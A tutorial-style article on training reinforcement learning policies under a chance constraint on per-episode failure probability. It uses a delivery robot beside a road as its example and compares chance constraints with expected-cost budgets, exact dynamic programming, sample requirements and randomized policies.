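# Training a policy under an explicit limit on its probability of failure per episode

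## Policies, episodes and a limit on failure

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for building controllers by trial and error. A program tries actions, in a simulator or on a real machine, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. In the standard version, an accident matters only through its effect on the reward, and a designer who will accept one accident in a thousand runs has no obvious way to translate that into a reward value. In chance-constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets the one-in-a-thousand limit separately, and training searches for the controller that earns the most reward within that limit.

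The example throughout is a delivery robot that makes trips of 100 steps along a path beside a road. A trip fails if the robot enters the road at any step. The designer will tolerate one failure in 1,000 trips. The robot can keep a wider margin from the road, but that takes more time.

### From states and actions to a failure probability

The *state* is the information that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position along the route, its distance from the road and its speed. An *action* is what the controller chooses at a step, such as a steering angle. The world then moves to a new state, partly at random, and the controller receives a reward. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, the task is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen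 and Sui, 2024) defines an MDP by its possible states and actions, transition probabilities, a fixed episode length, a reward function, a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, and a distribution over starting states. The definition in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) also allows the transition probabilities to change from step to step, which would suit a route where traffic gets heavier toward the end.

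An *episode* is one complete run, from a starting state to the end, and its *return* is the total reward it collects. A *policy*, written π, is the controller's rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind gives each action a probability that depends only on the present state. In *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) let the choice depend on the whole history of the episode. This matters under a limit on failure. A robot that has already failed a trip by straying into the road cannot fail that trip again, so its best next move may differ from that of a robot in the same spot that has not failed. In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) note that a limit covering a whole path can make the best policy depend on history,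 and may even require it to randomize.

The *failure event* F is the set of episodes that count as failed. One step in the road and fifty steps in the road put a trip in F equally. The *indicator* of F, written 1_F, is 1 for a failed episode and 0 for any other, so its average is the *failure probability* p:

E[1_F] = 1 · P(F) + 0 · (1 − P(F)) = P(F) = p

The algebra is trivial, but it matters for training, because reinforcement learning is machinery for estimating and improving averages, and the indicator turns a probability into one. With a *target* δ for the largest failure probability the designer allows, and R for the return, the problem is:

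maximize E[R] over policies π, subject to p ≤ δ

The requirement p ≤ δ is a *chance constraint*. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent requirement that the robot stay in a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026), an episode instead fails when its accumulated cost exceeds a budget, for example when a battery on a power grid wears too much in one run.

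The probability p is an average over trips, which vary in where they start, any random choices the policy makes, and how the world responds. Suppose a tenth of the robot's trips start from an awkward depot, and the robot fails on 1 percent of those and on no others. Then p is 0.001 and the policy passes, even though trips from that depot fail ten times as often as the average. A designer who objects to this can impose the limit from a given starting state, as Cordiano, He and De Schutter do.

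There may also be no policy that meets the target. In that case, Brázdil and colleagues take the policies with the lowest failure probability and choose the one with the highest expected reward.

If failed episodes have a low cost, a policy can reduce its average cost by deliberately failing as often as the limit allows. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, give a one-step example. One action costs nothing and always fails, while the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The constraint requires success in at least 25 percent of episodes. Always choosing the second action would succeed in 50 percent, but the policy that minimizes average cost chooses each action with equal probability, which reduces success to exactly 25 percent and halves the cost. They found the same behavior in a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target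 safely with probability 0.6. Under the usual formulation, the robot sometimes gave up on the delivery and took a long, safe route the rest of the time. When the objective counted only the costs of successful trips, the average cost of a successful trip fell from 21.8 to 19.7.

Accepting some violations in exchange for savings may be sensible when a thermostat lets a room get slightly too warm, but not when a robot enters traffic. In the running example, a trip that enters the road therefore earns nothing, and any other trip earns a positive amount that gets smaller the longer the trip takes.

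### One limit for the trip, or one for each step

The robot's constraint covers all 100 steps together, which makes it a *joint* chance constraint:

P(in the road at step 1, or step 2, …, or step 100) ≤ δ

An *individual* chance constraint covers one step at a time, with its own allowance δ_t:

P(in the road at step t) ≤ δ_t, for each t from 1 to 100

The same distinction applies to several hazards within one step, say a road on one side and a canal on the other.

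When each step is allowed a failure probability of 0.001, the whole trip can have a much higher one. If the robot's errors at different steps are independent and each step uses its full allowance, the trip fails with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. If a single error instead determines the outcome of all 100 steps, they fail together or not at all, and the trip's failure probability stays at 0.1 percent. Individual constraints don't distinguish between these cases because they leave out how the steps depend on one another.

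Control engineers often use a stagewise limit, which keeps the chance of a violation at the next step small, given the current state. Cordiano and colleagues contrast it with joint constraints, which they also call mission-wide. A limit of one failed trip in a thousand is mission-wide, and a controller that keeps the risk at each step to one in a thousand may still exceed it.

People use individual constraints anyway because they are easier to handle. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, describe two ways of converting a joint constraint into individual ones. The first uses the union bound to divide δ among the individual constraints. The second tracks only the worst moment. Let M be the furthest the robot gets past the road's edge at any step of the trip, with M negative if it never reaches the edge. The trip is safe exactly when M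 ≤ 0, so the 100-part requirement is equivalent to the single condition P(M ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. But the maximum of 100 simple functions is usually not simple, and Geng and Xie warn that taking it can destroy the structure that made the separate constraints tractable.

### From heating oil to policies

Chance constraints are much older than reinforcement learning. In the 1950s, Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds studied how Standard Oil of New Jersey should schedule its heating oil when demand depended on the weather. They published this work in 1958 as *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the team first modeled the problem as a game against nature, but gave this up because it treated the weather as a malevolent opponent who could see the company's plans. The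 company's policy was to supply all demand, but in some winters this would be impossible, as had already happened more than once. So the team wrote the policy as a rule that had to hold almost all the time. Charnes and Cooper set out the general method in 1959, in *Chance-Constrained Programming*.

Bruce Miller and Harvey Wagner studied joint constraints a little later, in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965). A joint constraint limits the probability that several random conditions all hold. When the random quantities are independent, that probability is a product of separate ones, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that standard optimization methods could handle for many common distributions. The problem remained difficult for other kinds of randomness.

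The 1959 paper already studied sequential decision rules, which can react to events as reinforcement learning policies do. It approximated the best rules by rules of a prescribed form, the simplest of which is a one-off decision. Hillier (1966), in *Chance-Constrained Programming with 0-1 or Bounded Decision Variables*, starts from this simplest form, which the literature calls a zero-order rule. Under such a rule, the planner fixes every quantity before observing anything random, so a company would set January's output in October. A linear rule might instead set January's output at a base amount plus some multiple of December's demand, and the planner would choose the base and the multiple.

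A policy in an MDP descends from these rules, usually with a neural network in place of the linear formula. The larger change is that the policy affects the distribution of states that the constraint refers to. Hillier assumes that the planner's choice does not affect the distribution of the random quantities, which is reasonable for oil, since refinery output does not change the weather. But a robot's steering at step 10 determines where it is at step 11, and therefore how large a gust it would take to push it into the road. Charnes and Cooper's framework also assumed the distributions were known, whereas a robot that learns by trial and error usually has only data from its own trips.

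Dynamic programming, the standard method for multi-step decisions, could not easily handle joint constraints. Ono, Pavone and colleagues explain in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* that existing methods needed constraints that add up step by step, as costs do, but the probability of failing at least once does not add up this way.

### The robot's exact margin

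The base version of the running example can be solved by hand. The policy chooses only the margin m between the robot's intended line and the road. At the start of each trip, a sideways error e is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Positive values push the robot toward the road. The error stays the same for all 100 steps, as it might with a badly calibrated position sensor. The robot's true distance from the road is m − e at every step, so the trip fails exactly when e is larger than m.

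Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Dividing the error by σ makes it standard normal, which gives:

p = P(e > m) = P(e/σ > m/σ) = 1 − Φ(m/σ)

The requirement p ≤ 0.001 therefore means Φ(m/σ) ≥ 0.999. Since Φ rises steadily, we can invert it:

m ≥ Φ⁻¹(0.999) · σ ≈ 3.09σ

If σ is 10 centimeters, the robot needs a margin of about 31 centimeters. A margin of 3σ is slightly too small, because it allows 1.35 failures per 1,000 trips. A target ten times stricter, one failure in 10,000, requires 3.72σ, or about 6 centimeters more. If the path leaves room for a margin of only 2σ, the robot will fail on at least 2.3 percent of its trips, so no policy of this kind can meet the target.

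Whether the constraint changes the robot's behavior depends on the reward. Suppose a delivery is worth 1 point, minus 0.01 for each σ of margin, and a failed trip is worth nothing. A robot that simply maximizes its average return will choose a margin of about 2.7σ and fail on roughly 3.4 trips in 1,000. Under the limit, it will choose 3.09σ and stop there, because more margin would only make trips slower. This lowers the average return by about 0.15 percent. The designer could have reached the same margin by adding a penalty for each failure to the reward, but would first have had to work out the right penalty.

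This calculation is easy only because the setup is simple. The error is the same at every step, so the joint constraint reduces to an individual one. The error's distribution is known and normal, and the policy is a single number. Geng and Xie suggest that an individual constraint with normal errors may be the only case that is easy to solve. In general, chance-constrained optimization is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time, and even computing the failure probability of one proposed solution can be intractable.

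Before choosing an algorithm for a real robot, the designer must decide whether the requirement is really a limit on the probability of failure or whether a budget for average cost would be enough. If it is a probability and the dynamics are known, it may be possible to find an exact solution. Otherwise the designer can divide δ among the steps, or replace the probability with something easier to optimize, such as the average loss in the worst episodes, and accept somewhat less reward. When training uses sampled trips, a batch of 100 at the target failure rate will usually contain no failures, so the designer needs another way to learn which actions are dangerous. The designer must then decide how heavily to penalize failure during training, how many fresh trips a finished policy must pass before it is deployed, and how much those results allow the designer to promise the people who use the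 road.

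## How a failure probability differs from an expected-cost budget

Most methods for training a controller under a safety limit apply that limit to an average. Wachi and colleagues list more than twenty representative works that cap the expected total cost of an episode, and only four that use a joint chance constraint. They add that it is easiest for a designer to use an algorithm from an open-source library, and most of those algorithms limit cumulative cost. A designer who wants at most one failed trip in 1,000 therefore needs to know which cost budgets are equivalent to that limit.

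### A limit on average cost

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, is an MDP with a second number attached to each step. Besides earning a reward, the controller incurs a cost c(s, a), usually zero or positive, that depends on the state s and the action a. If C is the total cost of an episode and b is the budget, the problem is:

maximize E[R] over policies π, subject to E[C] ≤ b

The cost might be 1 for each step in the road, or the battery wear from each burst of acceleration.

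This form is convenient because expected cost depends only on how often each state and action occurs. Let x(s, a) be the average number of steps per episode at which the controller is in state s and takes action a. Then

E[C] = Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a), summed over all states and actions

If the robot takes a narrow corner at full speed twice per trip on average, and each of those steps costs 0.01, the corner adds 0.02 to the expected cost. The expected return is the same kind of sum, so both are linear in x. The constraints on x are also linear. They require the robot to leave each state as often as it enters it, except where trips start and end. As Lu and Yi note, a designer who knows the transition probabilities can therefore find the best policy with a linear program, which standard solvers can handle even when it is very large.

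Model-free learners also benefit. Wachi and colleagues point out that the expected total of a weighted sum of reward and cost equals the same weighted sum of their separate expected totals, as long as both use the same discount factor. The designer can therefore choose a penalty weight λ, subtract λc from the reward at every step, and train with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The failure probability doesn't fit this scheme if the state holds only things like position and speed. From x, the designer can work out how much time the robot spends in the road on average, but not how that time divides among trips. Ten steps in the road could all come from one trip, or from ten trips with one step each.

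### When the two requirements are the same

There is one cost for which the budget and the chance constraint coincide exactly. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, treat failure as the end of the episode. When the system enters an error state, it incurs a cost of 1 and moves to a resting state where nothing further happens. Every other step costs zero. The total cost C is then 1 for a failed episode and 0 for any other, so it is the indicator 1_F from the previous section, and its average is the failure probability:

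E[C] = E[1_F] = p

With this cost, setting the budget to b = δ makes the expected-cost constraint equivalent to the chance constraint. The proof requires that a failure add exactly 1 to the cost, that this happen at most once per episode, and that the sum be undiscounted.

The robot's designer can meet these conditions by ending a trip as soon as the robot enters the road. A failed trip earns no reward anyway, so stopping it early does not change the return. In other tasks, the episode must continue after a failure. For example, a building that gets too warm at noon still needs cooling in the afternoon. The designer can then add a bit to the state to record whether a failure has happened, and assign a cost of 1 only when the bit changes. Schmid and colleagues also mention this technique.

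Geibel and Wysotzki considered the more obvious alternative of giving a large negative reward for entering an error state. The learner will then generally avoid such states, but the designer still won't know how likely it is to enter one. They also thought it inappropriate to mix some harms into the return. In a chemical plant, for example, the return is the yield, and a designer might reasonably refuse to measure the harm of an explosion in units of yield.

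Charging a cost of 1 only at the moment of failure makes the expected cost equal p, but it gives the learner little information. Mestres and colleagues found that this 0-or-1 version of the constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse. For their experiments on a humanoid robot and a small drone, they switched to a discounted cost that accumulates at every unsafe step and includes a smooth term that rewards the robot for staying well inside the safe set. Changes like these make training easier, but each can break that equality.

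### Repeated and discounted charges

Suppose the designer charges 1 for every step in the road and lets the trip continue. One policy enters the road on 1 trip in 1,000 and stays there for 50 steps. Another enters on 1 trip in 20 and gets out after a single step. Their average costs are equal:

0.001 × 50 = 0.05 and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

The first policy meets the target of one failure in 1,000 trips, while the second fails 50 times as often. No budget on the average number of unsafe steps can accept the first and reject the second. A budget of 0.001 would guarantee the target, because every failed trip contains at least one unsafe step, but it would reject both policies.

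A limit on the average probability of being unsafe at each step can sound strict but still let many episodes fail. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a chance constraint with a requirement on the probability of being safe, averaged over the steps of the episode. Any policy that keeps whole episodes safe with probability 1 − δ also meets this averaged requirement, but a policy can meet the averaged requirement without keeping whole episodes safe that often. For example, a robot that stays out of the road for 99.9 percent of its steps averages 0.1 unsafe steps per 100-step trip. If each failed trip has only one unsafe step, the robot fails on one trip in ten.

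Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) note in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can satisfy a CMDP's constraint even if it commits a violation in every episode, provided the violations are small enough to fit the budget. With a budget of one unsafe step per trip, the robot could clip the road on every delivery. They argue that this makes CMDPs a poor fit for tasks like autonomous driving, where even one collision is unacceptable.

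Discounting breaks the equality even when the charge falls only once. Many reinforcement learning algorithms multiply whatever happens at step t by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 counts as 0.99^100, or about 0.366. If all the robot's failures happen at the last step, a budget of 0.001 admits a failure probability of

0.001 / 0.366 ≈ 0.0027

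which is nearly three times the target. If failures are spread evenly over the trip, the budget admits about 0.0016. The distortion also gives training a reason to move danger toward the end of the route, where it is cheaper. A robot might hug the road for the last 20 steps to make up time it spent being careful at the start.

Mestres and colleagues calculate how much discounting can weaken the guarantee when every unsafe step incurs a cost. They scale the budget down along with the discounted costs, which removes part of the problem. The failure probability can still be as high as κ times δ, where κ is the average of 1/γ^t over the steps of the episode. For a 100-step episode, κ is about 1.7 when γ is 0.99 and 1.05 when γ is 0.999. Dividing the budget by κ restores the guarantee but makes the constraint stricter. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained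 Markov Decision Processes* that keeping within a discounted budget guarantees their chance constraint if the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the constraint covers few enough steps.

### Total cost above a threshold

In some tasks, an episode fails when its total cost C exceeds a threshold d, even though no single step is a failure. A battery might wear too much in one run, for example. The average of C is then a poor guide to P(C > d). Suppose a robot may spend at most 10 seconds of each trip within a hand's breadth of the road. A policy that spends 5 seconds there on every trip never fails. Another policy spends 20 seconds there on a quarter of its trips and none on the rest, so it also averages 5 seconds but fails 25 percent of the time.

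*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes the same problem in how researchers test safe reinforcement learning. Evaluations on Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, commonly report aggregate cost per episode. A policy can meet its budget on that measure even if a small fraction of its episodes far exceed the budget.

The average does give an upper limit on the failure probability if costs are never negative. Every failed episode costs more than d, so failed episodes alone contribute at least d · P(C > d) to the average. Rearranging gives *Markov's inequality*:

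P(C > d) ≤ E[C] / d

A budget of E[C] ≤ δd therefore guarantees P(C > d) ≤ δ, but it can be extremely strict. With δ = 0.001 and d = 10 seconds, the robot may average only 0.01 seconds near the road per episode. The policy that always spends 5 seconds there exceeds this budget by a factor of 500, even though it never fails. The bound is nearly tight only when failed episodes barely exceed the threshold and all others have C close to zero.

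If costs can be negative, even this guarantee no longer holds. Costs can be negative in some versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's preferences among responses. These versions give each response a harm score, treat a score of zero or less as safe, and require the average score over all prompts to be at most zero. Nine responses that score −1 can then offset one that scores +9, a problem that *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls "safety compensation". *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) also argues that an expected-cost limit is often inadequate when rare, severe harms matter, and instead compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model.

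### A test on a power network

Lu and Yi measured how much return a designer gives up by using the Markov budget. They simulated a power grid, using a standard 14-bus test network (a bus is a junction where lines meet), with a controller that operates a battery at one bus. There are 176 states, each combining the battery's charge, the time of day and the level of demand. The controller has five actions: two charging rates, two discharging rates and idling. The reward is a normalized operating benefit, and the cost is how far the most heavily loaded line exceeds its capacity.

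An episode fails if its discounted total overload exceeds 0.30, and the target failure probability is δ = 0.15. The corresponding Markov budget is 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. Both constraints were applied to the same 145 policies. Of these, 144 charge and discharge at preset thresholds, and one leaves the battery idle. The expected-cost constraint also allowed drawing one of these policies at random at the start of each episode and following it throughout.

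| Requirement | Best return, transition probabilities known | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint, single policy | 4.46376 | none |
| Expected-cost budget, random mixture | 4.45525 | 0.19 percent |
| Expected-cost budget, single policy | 4.45213 | 0.26 percent |

The gap in return is tiny, but the two learners differed much more in the data they needed. Neither was given the transition probabilities, so each drew N sample transitions for every state-action pair and accepted a policy only if a pessimistic estimate stayed within its limit. Lu and Yi ran 60 trials at each N.

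The chance-constrained learner returned no policy for N up to 1,000, but it returned one in 59 of 60 trials at 1,500 and in every trial at larger sizes. From 1,500 to 3,500 samples, it chose the same policy that is best under the Markov budget without mixing, so the additional policies allowed by the chance constraint had not yet improved its return. It found the best chance-constrained policy in 52 trials at 4,000 samples and in all 60 at 5,000. The expected-cost learner returned no policy at any size up to 10,000. At 20,000, the next size tested, it returned a policy in every trial, with an average return of 4.45271. With a million samples per pair, the average rose to 4.45489.

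These figures don't apply to the robot. A target of 0.15 is 150 times looser than one in 1,000, and the size of the gap depends on which of the 145 policies lie between the two limits. In Lu and Yi's second test, a synthetic task, the loss is much larger. The controller makes up to eight choices in a row, each between a safe action and a risky one that pays more. Either action can lead to a bad state, which costs 1 and ends the episode, but the risky one is far more likely to. The threshold was 0.50 and δ was 0.13, so the Markov budget was 0.065. The best chance-constrained policy returned 4.40376. With 8 million samples per pair, the expected-cost learner averaged 3.90793, about 11 percent less.

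Most of that loss came from the conversion through Markov's inequality. A failure here has a discounted cost between 0.5 and 1, but the inequality must hold even if that cost is only slightly above 0.5, so the budget can exclude policies that fail little more than half as often as the target allows. A designer could instead have given the bad state an undiscounted cost of 1 and set the budget to 0.13. In this task, that budget is nearly equivalent to the chance constraint, because few episodes last long enough for discounting to bring a failure's cost below the threshold.

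### What the probability covers

Even after choosing a probability, the designer has to decide what to average it over. An average over starting states can hide a concentration of risk, as the awkward depot showed, and so can an average over the policy's own random choices. Suppose a policy picks a controller at random before each trip, and one time in ten it picks a reckless one that fails on 1 trip in 100. If the policy never fails otherwise, its overall failure rate is 1 trip in 1,000, which meets the target.

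Shen and colleagues use a stricter requirement. Whenever the system is in a safe state, the next T steps must all be safe with probability at least 1 − α, where α plays the role of δ. This protects trips from the awkward depot, but it may be impossible to satisfy. A robot that is a centimeter outside the road and rolling toward it is still in a safe state, yet no policy can keep it safe. A new window also starts at every step. With 10-step windows and α = 0.001, a 100-step trip contains ten windows end to end, and the robot could fail on about 1 percent of trips. For training, Shen and colleagues went back to averaging over starting states because the existing software works that way.

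A harder choice arises when the designer is unsure of the model itself. Suppose the robot's sideways error has a standard deviation of 10 centimeters with probability 0.9 and 15 centimeters with probability 0.1, and nobody knows which. It is the same on every trip. At least three requirements could go by the name "one failure in 1,000":

| Requirement | Margin needed |
|---|---|
| The target holds with 90 percent confidence | 31 cm |
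| Failure probability, averaged over both cases, is at most 0.001 | 36 cm |
| The target holds in both cases | 46 cm |

If the larger error is the true one, the robot fails on about 20 trips in 1,000 with a margin of 31 centimeters and about 8 in 1,000 with a margin of 36. The averaged figure of one in 1,000 correctly describes the designer's uncertainty, but no robot will ever fail at that rate. Residents along the route would probably want to know which of the three the designer meant.

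*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these kinds of randomness. Its safety requirement is an expected-cost budget, with the expectation taken over the starting state and the noise in the real system. A separate probability, taken over the randomness of learning and of sampling candidate models, applies to the claim that every policy the method selects, during training and at the end, stays within the budget. A designer with a chance constraint can likewise state a failure rate per trip and a separate level of confidence in that rate.

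### Where an average is the better limit

If harm adds up, a budget on expected cost is the right requirement. Suppose each time the robot's wheels scrape the curb, they lose two cents' worth of rubber. Over 10,000 trips, the bill will be close to 10,000 times the average per trip, however the scrapes are spread among trips. A chance constraint on scraping at all would favor a policy that scrapes 50 times on one trip in 1,000 over one that scrapes once on every twentieth trip, although both cost the same on average. The building in Schmid and colleagues' example, which reaches 26 °C on a summer day instead of the intended 23 °C, is arguably similar, because its manager may care most about the total hours of discomfort over the season.

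Chance constraints also don't account for how bad a failure is. Once a trip's total cost has passed the threshold d, further cost doesn't affect the chance constraint, but it still counts toward an expected-cost budget.

This can matter even for the road. Suppose each step in the road carries a 1 percent chance of being hit by a car, and compare the two policies that both average 0.05 unsafe steps. The policy that enters rarely but stays for 50 steps gets hit on about 39 percent of the trips on which it enters, or roughly 4 trips in 10,000 overall. The policy that enters 50 times as often, for one step each time, gets hit on 5 trips in 10,000. The two are almost equally dangerous in terms of collisions, which the average time in the road predicted better than the probability of entering it. A designer who accepts those figures should define failure as a collision. The running example counts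 any entry as a failure, which makes sense if the robot could cause a crash just by appearing in front of a driver.

A designer can use both kinds of limit together. The framework of Mestres and colleagues extends to several constraints, so the robot could have a chance constraint on entering the road and an expected-cost budget for wear on its wheels.

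## Solving the problem when the dynamics are known

Suppose the designer has a complete model of the robot, with the probability of each next state for every state and action. Without a failure limit, dynamic programming can solve the problem by working backward from the last step, choosing the best action in each state given the value of the later steps. A limit on the probability of failure over the whole trip doesn't fit this method directly, because you can't tell from the robot's position at step 60 whether it has already strayed into the road.

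### Recording what has already happened

The solution is the extra bit of state from the previous section. Let x_t be the robot's ordinary state at step t, and let the bit, or flag, b_t be 1 if the trip has been safe so far and 0 if it has failed:

b_{t+1} = b_t if x_{t+1} is safe, and 0 otherwise

Once the flag drops to 0, it stays there. Adding it at most doubles the number of states, and its average value at the end of the trip is 1 − p. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) used a binary variable in this way to turn a chance constraint into a limit on an average. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) built a full solution method on the flag.

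The designer can now calculate the failure probability of any policy backward. Let q_k(x) be the probability that a trip fails during its last k steps, if it is in state x and hasn't failed yet. If the policy takes action a in that state, then

q_k(x) = Σ P(x′ | x, a) · q_{k−1}(x′), summed over next states x′

where q is 1 for any state in the road, and q_0 is 0 for any safe state.

For a small example, suppose the robot is either at a safe distance from the road or at its edge. From a safe distance, it stays there with probability 0.99 and drifts to the edge with probability 0.01. From the edge, it gets back to a safe distance with probability 0.80, stays at the edge with probability 0.19 and enters the road with probability 0.01. With one step left, only a robot at the edge can fail. With two steps left, the calculation is:

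edge: 0.80 × 0 + 0.19 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0119

safe distance: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

These numbers feed into the next row:

| Steps left | Failure probability from a safe distance | Failure probability from the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0119 |
| 3 | 0.000218 | 0.012341 |

Over 100 steps from a safe distance, the failure probability reaches about 0.012, or twelve times the target. The result changes if the robot can also brake at the edge. Braking lowers its chance of entering the road to 0.0005 and otherwise leaves it at the edge. If the designer takes the smallest value over the available actions at each step, the recursion gives the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve. Here it is about 0.0006, so the target is feasible. Schmid and colleagues run this check first. They also check whether the policy that is best when failure is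 ignored already meets the limit, because it would then be the solution.

### When the budget is a quantity and the model is an estimate

If an episode fails when its total cost exceeds a budget, the state must include how much of the budget remains, not just a yes-or-no flag. The remaining budget can take any value, so Lu and Yi round it to a grid. They round the starting budget down and each cost up, so the rounded budget runs out no later than the real one. In discounted problems that never end, they also set aside part of the budget for all costs after a cutoff step.

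Suppose the robot may spend at most 10 seconds per trip within a hand's breadth of the road, and on one trip it comes that close three times, for 2.3, 3.1 and 3.4 seconds. The total is 8.8 seconds, so the trip is safe. If each time is rounded up to a whole second, the total becomes 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 seconds, and the test counts the trip as a failure. Rounding up to tenths of a second avoids this error, but the table then needs about ten times as many budget values. The recursion for q is the same as before, except for the extra budget coordinate.

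Lu and Yi also address the case where the model is only an estimate. They assume a simulator that can start in any state and use it to draw n next states for each state-action pair. At each step of the recursion, they consider every transition distribution that fits these samples reasonably well, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and use the one that makes failure most likely. With high probability, the true model is among those considered, and the computed failure probability is then at least the true one.

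This caution requires many samples when failures are rare. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs, each with at most three possible next states, and the designer wants 95 percent confidence. If 1,000 samples from the edge include no entries into the road, the upper limit on the entry probability from Lu and Yi's formula is still 2.1 percent. Bringing it below 0.1 percent takes about 28,000 samples without an entry. However, the same samples can be used to certify any policy, including one chosen after looking at the data, because the uncertainty is about individual transitions.

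Lu and Yi prove that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of samples needed is

|S||A| · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor and ε is the acceptable loss of return. The margin ρ is the distance from the limit. The returned policy must fail with probability at most δ, but its return is compared only with policies that fail the rounded test with probability at most δ − ρ. The first term is the usual price of estimating returns. The second is the price of telling a policy just inside the limit from one just outside it. The error in an observed frequency shrinks like 1/√n, so halving the margin requires four times as many samples.

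A policy's margin under the real constraint can disappear after rounding if its total cost often falls just below the threshold, because the rounded test then counts many of its safe episodes as failures. Lu and Yi show that a policy with a margin of 2ρ under the real constraint keeps a margin of ρ after rounding if its total cost lands in the narrow strip below the threshold with probability at most ρ.

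With δ = 0.001, ρ must be smaller than 0.001. If ρ is 0.0005, 1/ρ² is 4 million. With 100 steps and the figures above, the condition in Lu and Yi's proof requires roughly 800 billion samples per state-action pair. Their storage experiment, which had a looser limit of 0.15, needed only 5,000 to find the best policy in every trial.

Lu and Yi also prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no learner can avoid the 1/ρ² term. But the problems they use to prove this have failure limits above 20 percent, and rare events may take fewer samples to certify. For example, distinguishing a coin with a 0.0005 probability of heads from one with a 0.001 probability takes a number of tosses that grows like δ/ρ² rather than 1/ρ². Here δ/ρ² is 4,000, and the number of tosses is a constant multiple of that. The lower bound doesn't rule out a similar reduction in samples for policies with a very small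 δ.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

The recursion for q measures safety but does not include reward. To include it, the designer can subtract a penalty λ from the reward once, when the flag drops to 0. With the flag in the state, this is an ordinary dynamic program, and it has an optimal deterministic policy for any fixed λ. A higher λ never gives a less safe policy, so it seems enough to raise λ until the failure probability falls to δ.

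That doesn't always work. Suppose the robot has only two policies. The risky one returns 10 on average and fails with probability 0.004, while the safe one returns 6 and never fails. With δ = 0.001, the risky policy isn't allowed, but the robot can use it in a fraction w of its episodes as long as 0.004w ≤ 0.001. The best choice is w = 0.25, which gives

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7

No fixed penalty λ on failure makes this mixture the only optimal policy. The risky policy scores 10 − 0.004λ after the penalty and the safe one always scores 6, so the risky policy scores higher when λ is below 1,000 and the safe one scores higher when λ is above 1,000. At exactly 1,000, both policies and all mixtures of them tie, including mixtures that break the limit.

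The penalty still reveals how much return is possible. If a policy meets the limit, then p − δ is zero or negative, so its return is at most E[R] − λ(p − δ). The highest value of that expression over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the return of any allowed policy:

| Price λ | Policy with the best score | Upper bound on return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | risky | 10 |
| 500 | risky | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | tie | 7 |
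| 2,000 | safe | 8 |

The mixture achieves a return of 7, which equals the lowest bound. The *dual* problem is to find the penalty on failure that gives the lowest bound. When that bound equals the best achievable return, as it does here, *strong duality* holds. If the designer forbids randomness, the best return is 6, and the difference of 1 is a *duality gap*.

Schmid and colleagues prove that mixing two policies is always enough when there is one chance constraint. Each policy is a point on a graph of average return against failure probability. Choosing between two policies at random can give any point on the line between them, so the best mixture at the failure limit δ lies on the upper edge of the resulting shape. Every point on that edge is either a single policy or a mixture of two.

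The algorithm keeps one failure penalty that is too low and one that is too high, and repeatedly tests the midpoint. It then mixes the two resulting policies so that the failure probability is exactly δ. In the two-policy example, the starting range is 0 to 4,000, and any pair of penalties on either side of 1,000 gives the right mixture. In general, each test halves the bound on the remaining loss. In one simulation, 20 tests brought that bound below one millionth. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) also proves, for the problem with a flag, that a finite penalty and a mixed policy attain the optimum.

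Randomness doesn't always help. In the version of the robot problem solved by hand, the margin can take any value, and each increase adds less safety than the one before. The graph's upper edge is therefore curved, and a single margin of 3.09σ does better than any mixture. Mixing is more likely to help when the choice is between a few distinct routes. A policy with memory could mix without a real coin by using an irrelevant fact, such as the last two digits of the order number.

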